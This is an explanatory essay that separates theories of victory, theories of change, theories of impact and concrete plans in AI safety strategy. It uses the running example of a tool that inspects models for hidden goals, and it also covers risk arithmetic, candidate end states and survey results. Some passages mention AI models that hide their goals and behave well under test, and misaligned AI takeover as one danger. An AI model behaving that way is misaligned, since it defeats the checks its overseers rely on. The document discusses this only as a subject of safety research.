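# Theory of victory, theory of change, theory of impact and concrete plans in AI safety

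## Four terms and what each explains

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing grave harm, including causing human extinction. Much of that harm lies in the future, so researchers seeking money and the funders who grant it can rarely point to a disaster already averted. Instead, they explain how the work will reduce the danger. Four kinds of explanation are common: a theory of victory, a theory of change, a theory of impact and a concrete plan. People often use these names interchangeably, but the explanations are about different things, and different events would prove them wrong.

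Suppose five engineers are building a tool that inspects AI models for hidden goals, which a model pursues without any sign of them in its answers. The engineers could justify the project in any of four ways.

- As a theory of victory: humanity comes safely through the arrival of very capable AI because governments forbid the use of any model that fails an inspection, and tools like this one make inspection possible.
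- As a theory of change: if the engineers publish the tool and train the safety staff of three AI companies to use it, the staff will catch hidden goals before release, and the companies will retrain or shelve those models.
- As a theory of impact: a model with a hidden goal may behave well in every test, so research on reading a model's internal workings reduces risk by giving developers a check that good behaviour cannot fool.
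- As a concrete plan: by March two of the engineers will plant hidden goals in ten small models, by June the other three will run the tool on those models without knowing the goals, and if the tool finds fewer than seven the team will switch to its second-choice method.

Even if the engineers believe all four, some could turn out true and others false. If the tool finds nine hidden goals out of ten but no company ever uses it, the plan has succeeded and the theory of change has failed. If companies do use it but no government ever requires an inspection, the theory of change was right and the theory of victory was wrong.

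### Definitions

A theory of victory describes a lasting end state in which humanity has dealt with the risk from advanced AI, and how humanity gets there. Some authors call the end state an endgame. The usual candidate is existential security, in which the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin is negligible and stays so for a very long time. A treaty that halted dangerous AI development for five years and then lapsed would not count as an end state, though it might be a step towards one.

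A theory of change explains how a programme's activities lead through intermediate outcomes to a stated goal, and gives the assumptions behind each link. The goal can be far more modest than existential security, such as "three companies stop releasing models with hidden goals". A logic model charts the same programme's inputs (money, staff), activities, outputs (what the programme directly produces), outcomes (what changes as a result) and impact, but usually leaves out the reasons why one leads to the next.

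Those missing reasons can matter a lot. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss gives the example of a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. A logic model might show the budget, the classes, the number of trainees who finish and the number who find work. The theory of change adds the belief that connects these steps, that the young people lack jobs because they lack skills and work habits. Weiss lists several rival explanations, including a shortage of decent entry-level jobs. If that shortage is the real cause, the scheme could run its classes and see its trainees finish on schedule, yet still fail to get them work. The engineers similarly believe that companies release models with hidden goals because they cannot detect those goals. If competition would push the companies to release such models anyway, a better detector would change little.

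A theory of impact is an argument for how the results of a line of research would reduce risk. It usually covers a research agenda, meaning a body of work with a shared aim and method. The inspection tool belongs to the interpretability agenda, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. The engineers' theory of impact would therefore apply equally well to a dozen other interpretability teams. It gives a funder who accepts it a reason to fund the agenda, but no reason to choose these five people over the other teams.

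A concrete plan is a list of tasks with a person, a date and a fallback for each.

A story's level is the unit it is about. For each kind of story, the table lists its level, where it ends, who has to act for it to come true, and what evidence would count against it.

| | What unit does it cover? | Where does it end? | Who must act? | What evidence could show it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of victory | The whole field, plus the governments and companies that people in the field hope to move | At an end state, such as existential security | Everyone whose choices settle the outcome, most of whom have never heard of the theory | A necessary step proves infeasible, or the end state would not last. Most of this evidence is argument and forecast |
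| Theory of change | A programme | At the programme's stated goal | The staff, the people they serve, and outsiders whose help the theory assumes | An intermediate outcome fails to appear, or it appears and the next one does not follow |
| Logic model | A programme | At the box for impact | Mostly the staff | The numbers fall short of the chart, though this does not reveal which assumption failed |
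| Theory of impact | A research agenda | At a reduction in risk | The researchers, then whoever would use their results | The research fails, or it succeeds and nobody uses it |
| Concrete plan | A set of tasks | At the last task | Named people | A missed date or a failed test, often within months |

The stories differ most in the last column. The engineers will know by June whether their plan has failed, but they won't know by then whether governments will forbid uninspected models, and they may not know in ten years. A plan that goes well, though, is evidence only that the team could do the tasks. To judge whether the tasks were worth doing, we need one of the other three stories.

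### Backward chaining, intermediate goals and counterfactual effect

Backward chaining means starting from the end state and working out what must happen before it, step by step, until one reaches something that can be done now. For the inspection tool, the chain might start from an end state in which nobody puts a model with hidden goals in a position of power. For that, companies and governments must turn down models that fail inspection. To do so, they need an inspection method they trust, and they will not trust one until somebody has shown that it works on models whose hidden goals are already known. The first step is therefore to build ten such models this winter.

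Critics can dispute each step in the chain. For example, developers might find a way to train models without hidden goals, which would make the inspection unnecessary. Someone reasoning forward starts with the tool instead and considers what good it might do. Evaluators also often build theories of change by working backwards from the programme's goal, so the method is not unique to theories of victory.

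An intermediate goal lies partway along such a chain and is more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a single intervention. This definition is close to the one in Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which gives the global health example of developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. That goal is narrower than "improve health" but leaves open which laboratory should do what. In the engineers' case, "give regulators an inspection method they trust" is an intermediate goal and the tool is an intervention. For the survey, the think tank wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 and got 107 responses. The survey asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals.

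People who disagree about the end state can sometimes agree on an intermediate goal. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine high-level views about how to get through the transition to powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI developers looks desirable on almost all of them, while a larger American lead over China looks less valuable on the views that try to preserve an international balance of power. So a funder can back better cybersecurity without choosing among theories of victory, but will find that harder with a larger American lead.

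The counterfactual effect of a project is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Weiss cites a welfare-to-work scheme in San Diego that policy circles hailed as a great success. After two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs, and some of this difference had faded by a five-year follow-up. Counting only the participants who found work would have credited the scheme with jobs that many of them would have found anyway.

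The engineers have no control group, so they have to guess their counterfactual effect. If one of the three companies would have built much the same tool eight months later, the effect is eight months of earlier inspection, plus whatever makes the engineers' version better. If they hired two people away from a similar project, the effect is smaller. A theory of victory doesn't need to include any of this. Someone can correctly describe in detail how governments come to inspect every model without saying whether any particular team made a difference.

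### Where the terms come from

"Theory of victory" comes from military strategy. Colin Gray's *Nuclear Strategy* (1979), whose subtitle calls for "a theory of victory", questioned the value of arms control talks and weapons evaluations in a country with no firm strategic posture. Gray warned that if deterrence failed, the president could only surrender or carry on without a clear strategy. Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, made the broader complaint that strategists learn to align ends, ways and means but leave out the hypothesis about why the ways should produce the ends. Hoffman wanted that hypothesis stated openly so that others could test it. One of Hoffman's examples is containment, the American Cold War policy towards the Soviet Union, which rested on the diplomat George Kennan's judgement that the Soviet system would decay from within.

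Military writers have also argued over the word "victory". Hoffman prefers "theory of success" for national strategies, since their purpose is rarely to defeat an adversary. The first war against Iraq had a limited theory of victory, to free Kuwait, and Hoffman reads it as a triumph that did not bring long-term success. Brad Roberts, in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020), keeps "victory" for the rivalry with Russia and China, because the United States does face adversaries there, and they have war plans of their own. Roberts considers the objection that a country can win a war but lose the peace, and answers that a theory of victory must therefore cover the peace too.

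By Hoffman's reasoning, "success" would suit AI safety better than "victory", because most accounts of how the field might reach its aim do not involve defeating an enemy state. The field adopted "victory" anyway. The end states it aims for do have to last, which is close to what Roberts requires of a peace.

"Theory of change" comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. The Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* describes the first use of the phrase as hard to trace and credits Weiss with popularising it in 1995. Weiss was writing about community anti-poverty programmes that combined schooling, health care, housing and much else. Evaluators struggled to judge these programmes, partly because the people running them had seldom spelled out how they expected them to work. Weiss proposed that evaluators write down those assumptions and check which held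 and where the others broke down.

In AI governance, the term "theory of impact" goes back to a September 2020 essay by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. Dafoe (2020) offered a model of how research helps people make good decisions later on. He was writing about research across a whole field, but people now use the term more often for a single research agenda.

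"Concrete plan" is ordinary English and has no such history. Gray, whom Hoffman quotes with approval, did not accept a sharp line between plans and theories. He held that a military plan is a theory of how to secure a goal, and that until events unfold the commander is acting on that theory alone. This seems right for AI safety too. The engineers' schedule of tests rests on the assumption that they can learn something about large models from a tool that works on ten small ones. The schedule contains no defense of that assumption, and a reader who sees only names and dates could easily miss it. Roberts similarly complains that when a strategy leaves the logic connecting actions to outcomes implicit, nobody can test that logic, and it may not exist.

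### How people use the terms

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas tried to sort out this vocabulary in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review of key terms in the field. One table collects definitions of the terms researchers use to explain how a step taken now, such as a policy proposal, is supposed to serve a distant goal. It has separate entries for theory of impact, path to impact, theory of change and theory of victory. The heading for the whole group is "theories of change", so the same phrase refers to both the group and one of the terms in it.

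Right after the table, Maas merges two of the terms. The review proposes a new term, "strategic approach", for a cluster of views on AI governance that tend to go together. A strategic approach consists of shared assumptions about the problem, a reading of history, a set of intermediate goals and, as a single item, "a broad theory of victory and impact story" about what solving the problem would look like. The merger does little harm when the term describes a whole school of thought. It does more when applied to a research agenda, because an explanation of how the results would reduce risk can be mistaken for an explanation of how humanity would solve the whole problem.

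Other writers also blur distinctions between the terms. Rethink Priorities told its respondents in 2022 that a theory of victory was the main, high-level "plan" they would propose for managing transformative AI so that long-lasting good outcomes follow. The think tank added the quotation marks, which are needed because a plan of that kind has no named people or dates. Delaney and colleagues call their nine views "strategic visions" and subtitle their report "Mapping Pathways to Victory". *Visions of Victory*, a course unit by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, lists their framework alongside a 2024 essay that uses the older term, "theory of victory".

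Evaluators have had the same trouble for longer. According to the Center for Theory of Change, some of what programme developers present as theories of change are essentially log frames, which are similar to logic models and set out little more than a causal chain. Learning for Sustainability's *Using a theory of change (ToC) to better understand your program* likewise notes that people often use "logic model" and "theory of change" interchangeably. The standard definition doesn't tie a theory of change to one level either. The abstract of *Theories of Change* applies the term to any initiative, whether "a policy, a strategy, a program, or a project". Defence planners seem to have overused Hoffman's alternative, "theory of success". A contributor to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports hearing that it has become another meaningless buzzword.

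The scope of "victory" is also unsettled. One newcomer to the term took a theory of victory to be much like a theory of change, but describing only the top 5 percent of outcomes or better. The newcomer amended this definition after Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied that he uses the term for any outcome in which we succeed, whether that is the top 5 percent of outcomes or the top 20. He thinks success is less likely with AI than with climate change, so his theory of victory for climate change would include likelier outcomes.

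Muehlhauser's version is more useful because a theory of victory that describes success leaves open how likely that success is. One that describes only the top few percent of outcomes is improbable by definition, so nobody can criticize it for being unlikely.

They would first have to agree on what success is, and the word "victory" does not settle that either. A reader of Katzke and Bullock's *AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024) commented that human extinction could also be a theory of victory for anyone who regards AI systems as humanity's children and thinks humans should bow out once they can no longer contribute. The commenter did not share this view but named the well-known AI researchers Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton as supporters.

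## Starting from the end state: theories of victory

Katzke and Bullock, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, think AI governance should aim for existential security, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. They want people in the field to start from that end state and work out how to reach it.

### The case for a positive goal

Most work on AI risk starts from what could go wrong. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which respondents answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. These results give a minister 18 risks to prevent, but no description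 of a world in which they have been prevented.

Convergence Analysis compares AI governance to learning chess. New players keep falling into opening traps. They could learn to avoid each trap separately, but they often find it easier to learn an opening system, an arrangement of pieces they can set up without thinking much about the opponent's moves. Similarly, building one arrangement of the world in which the risk is negligible might be easier than blocking every route to catastrophe, and therefore more likely to succeed.

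Convergence Analysis also argues that people who focus on separate threats can work against each other. For example, one organisation might worry that terrorists will misuse AI, and persuade a government to move all advanced development into a single guarded project. Another might worry that a few people will use AI to seize power, and have spent years trying to keep development spread out. The first organisation would then have reduced the risk of terrorist misuse but increased the risk that a few people seize power. The group suspects that some organisations are already pursuing incompatible theories of victory, in some cases without having stated them.

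It is also impossible to be sure that a list of risks is complete. Dealing with all 24 risks in the Delphi study would not rule out a 25th. Someone who describes an end state can at least ask whether it would last, but answering that requires some idea of what might break it, so threat lists remain useful for testing end states.

A positive goal may cause more disagreement than a negative one, because nearly everyone counts extinction as a disaster but people disagree deeply about what a good future would be. Convergence Analysis avoids most of this disagreement by choosing a modest end state, in which humanity is safe and free to decide what to do next. It includes no account of human flourishing.

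The chess comparison makes AI governance look easier than it is. A chess player controls half the pieces, while people in AI governance control very few. Nobody has played their game before, so they also have no equivalent of the well-known chess openings, which thousands of people have played and found sound.

### How secure an end state must be

The first of Convergence Analysis's two conditions on the end state is existential security, which means the risk must stay negligible or keep falling. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier post from the same group, uses a short calculation to show why a low risk is not enough.

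Suppose the world gets the chance of an AI catastrophe down to 1 percent a year and holds it there. The chance of getting through a hundred years without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe within the century is about 63 percent. In general, if the yearly risk is r, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and the average wait for one is 1/r years. If r stays the same, the cumulative risk approaches 100 percent over time, however small r is, but it levels off below 100 percent if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough.

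| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | Over 99.99% | 100 years |
| 0.1%, constant | 9.5% | 63% | 1,000 years |
| One in a million, constant | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1 million years |
| 1% at first, then 5% lower each year than the year before | 18% | 18% | None, since the catastrophe may never come |

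The calculation counts against any theory of victory whose last step is "and then we keep the risk low". A government that held the risk at 1 percent a year could rightly expect no catastrophe in any given year, but one would still probably happen within a century.

A commenter on *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* pointed out that a constant risk would be fine if the average wait for a catastrophe were many millions of years, since people would then do better to spend their effort elsewhere. The author agreed. The calculation therefore rules out constant risk at the yearly levels people usually call low, but not one that is truly tiny. The commenter also expected nearly all the difficulty to lie in reaching an acceptable level. The author was less sure, and suggested that nuclear risk may have been acceptable after the fall of the Soviet Union provided that it kept falling, which it did not.

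Convergence Analysis offers a surprisingly loose example of a threshold, an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years. An average of 500 years means a risk of 0.2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over a century, which few people would call negligible. The threshold makes more sense alongside the other half of the group's definition, which requires security to last only long enough for humanity to plan carefully. On that reading, the end state is closer to a long breathing space than to permanent safety, and somebody would still have to use that time to reduce the risk further.

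The second condition is that the end state must keep humanity's options open. A worldwide dictatorship that kept AI risk at zero forever would meet the first condition but fail this one, as would a mediocre future that nobody could change. Convergence Analysis would like time for a "long reflection", in which people work out what relationship with AI they want.

The two conditions are in tension. An arrangement lasts longer if nobody can undo it, but keeping options open means that somebody can. If humanity can lift a ban on dangerous AI once it has good safeguards, it can also lift it without them. A theory of victory therefore has to specify who may change the arrangement, and how.

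### Plausible strategies that prescribe action

The strategy itself must be plausible and must prescribe action. Convergence Analysis considers it implausible that every major AI company could be convinced to stop voluntarily and at once. An unforeseen technical barrier might halt AI development for good, but this doesn't count as a strategy because nobody can act to bring it about. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the same group, considers a published scenario, described as more of a hope than a plan, in which aligning AI (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend) turns out to be much easier than expected.

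The plausibility condition rules out fewer strategies than one would like. Convergence Analysis considers three candidate strategies and finds serious obstacles to each, but still calls all three plausible, including one that would need more global coordination than the world has ever achieved. A funder choosing among theories of victory needs a stricter test that shows how plausible each one is.

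The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such a test, called "scenario scrutiny". Anyone who favours a policy must write a detailed, believable story in which it succeeds. The group thinks most AI policy proposals fail this test, because the writer finds the story hard to complete or discovers side effects along the way. In July 2026 it applied the test to its own proposal in *AI 2040*. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 to avoid a race, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026).

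In the story, the AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt the deal, though it does not expect them to, and predicts what would follow if they did. A critic can therefore dispute the predictions without arguing about whether Washington and Beijing would ever sign.

The day after the launch, Larsen (2026) complained in *Plan A* that nobody had publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth. Supporters of these proposals keep them abstract so that they fit many possible futures. Larsen thinks this makes them harder to judge, because a plan that nobody has worked through is more likely to contain hidden contradictions.

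That complaint is fair, but a completed scenario proves less than its length suggests, because every added detail makes the whole story less likely to happen exactly as written. Writing one still shows whether the steps fit together in at least one possible world, which is more than most theories of victory show.

### If-then rules

The last condition is the most demanding. Convergence Analysis wants a theory of victory to meet all the other conditions in every plausible scenario. A scenario is a combination of unknown facts, such as how soon very capable AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Hardly any single strategy could meet the conditions in all of them. The group concludes that a robust theory is probably a set of conditional rules that specify which end state to pursue in each scenario, and by which strategy.

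*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* provides a worked example. It compares three strategies against AI timelines and the difficulty of alignment, and its conclusions amount to roughly these rules:

- If very capable AI is a long way off and alignment is fairly easy, countries should develop it cooperatively. This strategy carries the least risk of its own.
- If AI will arrive sooner or alignment is moderately hard, and cooperation looks unlikely, seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable, though it carries the most risk of its own.
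- If alignment is very hard or AI will arrive extremely soon, a global moratorium may be necessary, even though it is the least viable of the three.

Rules like these are much better than a single bet, but they are hard to follow. The last rule requires the most difficult treaty when there is the least time to negotiate it. Switching from one rule to another is also difficult. For example, a government that has spent five years seeking an advantage over its rivals will struggle to persuade them that it now wants a moratorium for everyone's sake.

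Somebody also has to know which scenario they are in. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* gives reasons to doubt that anyone will. In a forecasting tournament on AI progress that began in 2019, forecasters did only slightly better than chance. In another, experts and skilled generalist forecasters debated for months and still did not converge on the risk from AI. Scenario planning is meant to cope with such uncertainty, but if-then rules still require a forecast, since nobody can apply a rule that begins "if alignment is very hard" without being able to tell whether it is.

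No one can check a theory against every scenario, either. The same post describes work by Kilian and colleagues, who listed 14 uncertain features of AI development with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They used a survey of experts and a computer method to reduce these to four, few enough for people to think about, but the four are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

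Larsen's complaint applies here, because a theory that has to hold in every scenario tends to be abstract, and an abstract theory is hard to test. The sensible compromise is to write several detailed scenarios that differ in the most important facts, and see which steps work in all of them. Larsen similarly asks for a large set of competing scenarios, some of them predictions and others plans.

### How one intervention can help one theory and harm another

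Convergence Analysis discusses three candidate theories of victory, which lead to quite different worlds. Under a moratorium, countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold, with no end date. Under what the group calls an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Under defensive acceleration, governments push defensive uses of AI, such as better cybersecurity, to keep them ahead of offensive uses.

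A worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model would give supporters of a moratorium most of what they want. It could be a disaster for supporters of an enforcer, because the enforcer has to be more capable than anything it polices, and nobody could build it under the cap. Supporters of defensive acceleration would lose the strongest tools for defence, though they might accept the cap for a few years while defences catch up.

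Public money for one country's leading AI project has nearly the opposite effects. It improves the prospects of an enforcer but damages those of a moratorium, because rivals will conclude that the country is racing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whom the essay quotes in favour of a moratorium, insists that if the moratorium begins in the United States, China must see that the Americans are not seeking an advantage.

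| | Moratorium | Single enforcer | Defensive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ceiling on training | Helps: it is the core of the policy | Harms: nobody can build the enforcer | Mostly harms: defenders lose their best tools |
| Public money for one country's leading project | Harms: rivals see a race | Helps: the project may gain a decisive lead | Depends on whether the project shares its defensive tools |
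| Free release of AI tools that repair software flaws | Little effect | Slightly harms: rivals become harder to coerce | Helps: this is the core of the policy |
| Tracking who owns advanced AI chips | Helps: inspectors can find violations | Helps: the enforcer can find rivals | Helps a little: governments can see who is building offensive systems |

Someone whose goal is only to "reduce AI risk" could support all four measures at once. The table's judgements are rough, and supporters of any of the three theories might disagree with some of them, but the conflict between the first two rows is hard to deny.

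When no theory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis recommends interventions that help several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. If few such interventions exist, the group would rather commit fully to one theory or a small compatible set. Raising public awareness could backfire, though. AI powerful enough to threaten everyone could also be powerful enough to win a war, so some people who learn about the risk will want their own country to build it first.

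Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compare a wider set of nine visions. They rate each one red, yellow or green on feasibility and on how it would deal with three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war brought on by competition over AI, and a small group's use of AI to concentrate power. They describe these ratings as subjective. They also classify the visions by whether companies or governments control AI development and whether development is centralized or distributed, as BlueDot Impact notes in its course unit on the framework.

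Grading feasibility is better than just calling a strategy plausible. The separate rating for concentration of power is also useful, because a single enforcer that worked perfectly against misaligned AI could still rate badly on it. But none of the four ratings covers how long the result would last. A vision could be rated green on all four and still leave the world with a risk of 0.1 percent a year afterwards, which compounds to 63 percent over a thousand years, as calculated above.

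Delaney and colleagues also reason in a different order. In their scheme, a person's views on open questions, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change geopolitics, help determine which vision they prefer, and that vision then informs the policies. The open questions are like the "if" in an if-then rule. Two people who favour different policies can trace their disagreement to a question about the world, and sometimes look for evidence to answer it.

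### Planning without past wins

Military theories of victory draw on centuries of wars. A commenter on Katzke and Bullock's essay objected that a theory of victory for AI safety has no such record to draw on.

Convergence Analysis looks for past theories of victory in the history of nuclear weapons, which it considers the richest precedent for a new technology that threatens human survival. Scientists and public figures proposed theories of victory for nuclear risk very early. The physicist Niels Bohr interested President Roosevelt in coordinating with the Soviet Union to avoid an arms race, but the effort failed after a bad meeting with Churchill. Albert Einstein called for a world government and hoped that a period of armed peace might persuade the Soviet bloc to join it. Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to force every country not closely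 allied with it to disarm. He accepted that this might take one or two wars, which he expected to be short. Einstein responded to the general idea of preventive war by saying that no military leader thought the Soviet Union would surrender without a costly ground invasion of Europe and Asia.

None of these theories came true. The world settled for deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other would destroy it in return. Convergence Analysis does not count this as existential security, because deterrence works only while the leaders of nuclear powers act rationally. The commenter is therefore right that there are no wins to study, at least in the case closest to AI.

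Einstein's plan needed Soviet consent and Russell's needed an American willingness to fight, and neither came in the four years before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Their failures are still informative because the two plans closely resemble the moratorium and the single enforcer. Anyone who proposes an AI enforcer today should say what it will do when a nuclear-armed rival refuses to obey.

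Convergence Analysis lists several limits to the comparison. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, but people want advanced AI for medicine and economic growth as well as for war. Only well-resourced states can build a bomb, and satellites can often spot the work, while a thief can copy a trained AI model. These differences make an AI moratorium harder than a nuclear one would have been. But if advanced AI might escape a country's control and pursue its own goals, each rival has a selfish reason to hold back that did not apply to nuclear weapons.

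Researchers tend to borrow individual ideas from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to adapt ideas about stability between rival powers and to govern the AI chip supply chain much as governments control fissile material. The AI Futures Project's scenario includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which echoes nuclear deterrence. By the standard that Convergence Analysis applies to nuclear weapons, such an arrangement could help reach an end state but could hardly be the end state itself.

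The AI Futures Project admits that its task is like predicting how best to fight a third world war, but with even less precedent. It points out that the American military still games out a war over Taiwan in great detail, and that climate bodies and pandemic planners also work through scenarios. This is a good defence of planning, but it doesn't show that the plans work, whether they are the project's or the military's. We can learn something from history about single steps, such as whether inspectors can keep track of dangerous materials, but not about how often a whole theory of victory succeeds, so any estimate of its chances is a judgement.

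### What surveys have found

Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey was the most direct attempt to find out which theories of victory people in the field hold. Open Philanthropy commissioned it, and Rethink Priorities justified it by citing the field's limited strategic clarity, which Muehlhauser had already described. About 47 percent of the people invited replied. They gave their theory of victory, their views on the listed intermediate goals, further goals of their own, an estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, and a date by which they expected transformative AI.

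Rethink Priorities did not make the survey's results fully public. It kept a summary in a folder that readers had to request access to. According to a comment on the announcement, one of the survey's authors in July 2023 opened the folder to anyone with the link, but the rules on sharing the results stayed in place. He opened it partly because he now saw the risks and benefits differently and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users.

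One product of the project has circulated freely, a list of five kinds of theory of victory by the survey's authors, Räuker and Aird. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* reproduces it:

- An international regime monitors AI development and stops unsafe projects.
- The United States, probably with allies, uses its influence to stop them.
- The leading companies give safety more weight, coordinate with one another and push for wider measures.
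- One company builds a minimal aligned AI with human-level general abilities, and uses it to end the period of greatest danger.
- Humanity tries many ways of reducing risk, keeps its institutions competent and adaptable, and muddles through.

The fifth probably doesn't meet the condition that a strategy prescribe action, although it may describe how humanity has survived most of its other problems. The list has no separate entry for defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term only in 2023, though the idea is older.

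The survey is best read as history, because respondents answered just before ChatGPT appeared and before most governments had paid much attention to advanced AI. Larger surveys since then have covered related questions. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected AI governance to look like by 2035. More than 80 percent expected it to be fragmented, and only 5 percent thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI development. These forecasts weigh against any theory of victory that depends on a single worldwide regime, although the people who propose such a regime are trying to change the outcome the experts expect.

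The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that pragmatic measures and sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks but not eliminate them. Most of the catastrophes they had in mind were far smaller than extinction. If pragmatic measures also reduced existential risk without eliminating it, they would provide more time but not an end state.

### Whether the field has to agree

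Delaney and colleagues found nine visions worth comparing, and CFR's experts agreed on almost nothing except how poor governance would be. This disagreement may make asking for theories of victory seem pointless. Perhaps nobody should start from an end state if the field will never settle on one.

In an unfinished report on perspectives in AI governance, Matthijs Maas distinguishes three things that people conflate when they complain that the field lacks direction. Strategic clarity means having a detailed, well-grounded account of the problem and a route from it to actions one can take soon. Strategic consensus means that nearly everyone shares the same account. Strategic coherence means that different groups' actions don't catastrophically interfere with one another.

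The objection shows only that consensus is unlikely. One group can have a clear view while another has an equally clear but different one. Maas suggests that a portfolio of such views might even be better than agreement, provided that the groups keep a minimum of coherence. This seems right, given how little anyone knows about which scenario is coming. If everyone had agreed on the wrong theory in 2022, nobody would have been working on the alternatives.

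Coherence is also the best reason to write theories of victory down. Two groups can't find out that their plans conflict if neither has said what it is aiming for. Convergence Analysis asks organisations to make their theories explicit and, where appropriate, public. That qualification is sensible, because a government that learns of a plan to restrain it may act first, and Rethink Priorities evidently saw some risk in publishing even a survey. But a theory kept private does little to prevent conflicts with the plans of people who haven't seen it.

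Writing the theories down will not make them compatible. A group that wants a moratorium and a group that wants its own country to build the enforcer can explain their plans to each other clearly and still work against each other. Both may support better security at AI companies, which Delaney and colleagues found desirable under almost every vision. But if one asks a government to cap training and the other asks it to fund a larger model, the government will have to choose between them.

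## Starting from activities: theories of change

The staff of a training programme can explain what they expect their courses to achieve and check within a year or two whether it happened, even though the programme can't cap the world's computing power or negotiate a treaty. Evaluators developed this method in anti-poverty programmes, and it also suits the fellowships and courses that bring people into AI safety.

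### Working backwards to the activities

Most organisations that write a theory of change already have a programme, so they tend to reason forwards from it. *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (Taplin, Clark et al., 2013) calls this "so-that" reasoning. Its example is a group that seeks media coverage of children without health insurance so that the public notices, so that policymakers take an interest, so that policies change, so that more children have insurance. Each step sounds plausible, but the group never asked whether a lack of media coverage was the obstacle to insuring more children.

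Taplin and colleagues recommend that the group instead work backwards from its goal and choose its activities last. At each step, it checks whether the preconditions, the things that must happen first, would together be enough to produce the outcome that depends on them. Every precondition has to be a change in the world, such as "all children are immunised", rather than something staff do, such as "immunise children". An organisation that works this way may well find that some of its current activities lead to none of the outcomes, and has to decide whether to keep them.

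Each link also needs a stated reason, and each outcome needs an indicator. A complete indicator specifies who will change, how many of them, by how much and by when. Taplin and colleagues give the example of a school programme that aims to have four in five of its fourth graders reading at grade level within two years.

A hypothetical fellowship pays 30 people a year to do three months of AI safety research with a mentor. Its staff might write the following theory of change, with the goal in the top row.

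| Outcome | Assumption behind the step up to the previous row | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| More capable people work on AI safety than would have without the fellowship | None, since this is the goal | At least 15 of the 30 fellows hold full-time safety jobs a year after finishing |
| Employers offer fellows jobs | Without the fellows, employers would have left the posts empty or hired someone weaker | At least 20 fellows get an offer within nine months |
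| Fellows can do research to the standard employers want | Lack of skill was what kept them out, and employers can recognise skill in a newcomer | Outside researchers judge at least 20 projects good enough to publish |
| Fellows finish a project with an experienced mentor | Three months is long enough to learn how to do research | At least 27 fellows finish |
| Capable people who were not already heading into the field join the fellowship | They can afford to take three months off | At least ten of the 30 have never applied for a safety job |

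The method's main strength is that the early links are easy to test. If outside researchers like 25 of the projects but employers make only eight offers, the problem is in hiring, and more teaching won't fix it. If fellows drop out in the first month, nobody has to wait a year to learn that something is wrong.

Weiss broke the theory behind a job-training scheme into even smaller steps. For the scheme to work, young people must hear about the training, sign up, attend, learn the skills and look for work. Jobs must exist in the trades they learned, employers must hire them, and they must stay. The full list has 15 steps, and many of them often fail. If each step worked for nine in ten of the people who reached it, only about one in five would get a lasting job. Weiss thought these failures explained why the best schemes raised employment by only 5 to 10 percent.

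Writing the steps down can also reveal that colleagues are working from different theories. Weiss imagines a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, but whose supervisor wants children to name their numbers and colours before anyone praises them. Their efforts could largely cancel out. A fellowship could have the same problem if its director wants to produce founders and its mentors want research assistants.

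Some assumptions are about conditions outside the programme, such as whether there are any jobs. Taplin and colleagues recommend adding these to the chart as preconditions, so that somebody has to check them. The invented fellowship hasn't done this. It assumes that employers would otherwise have left the posts empty or hired someone weaker, but none of its indicators tests that. Its first indicator counts every fellow with a job, including those who would have had one anyway, so it doesn't measure the fellowship's goal.

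### The ceiling of accountability

Funders of a safety fellowship hope to make an AI catastrophe less likely through the fellows' research, not just to help 30 people find work. But the fellowship's staff can't control what the fellows discover or whether AI companies use it.

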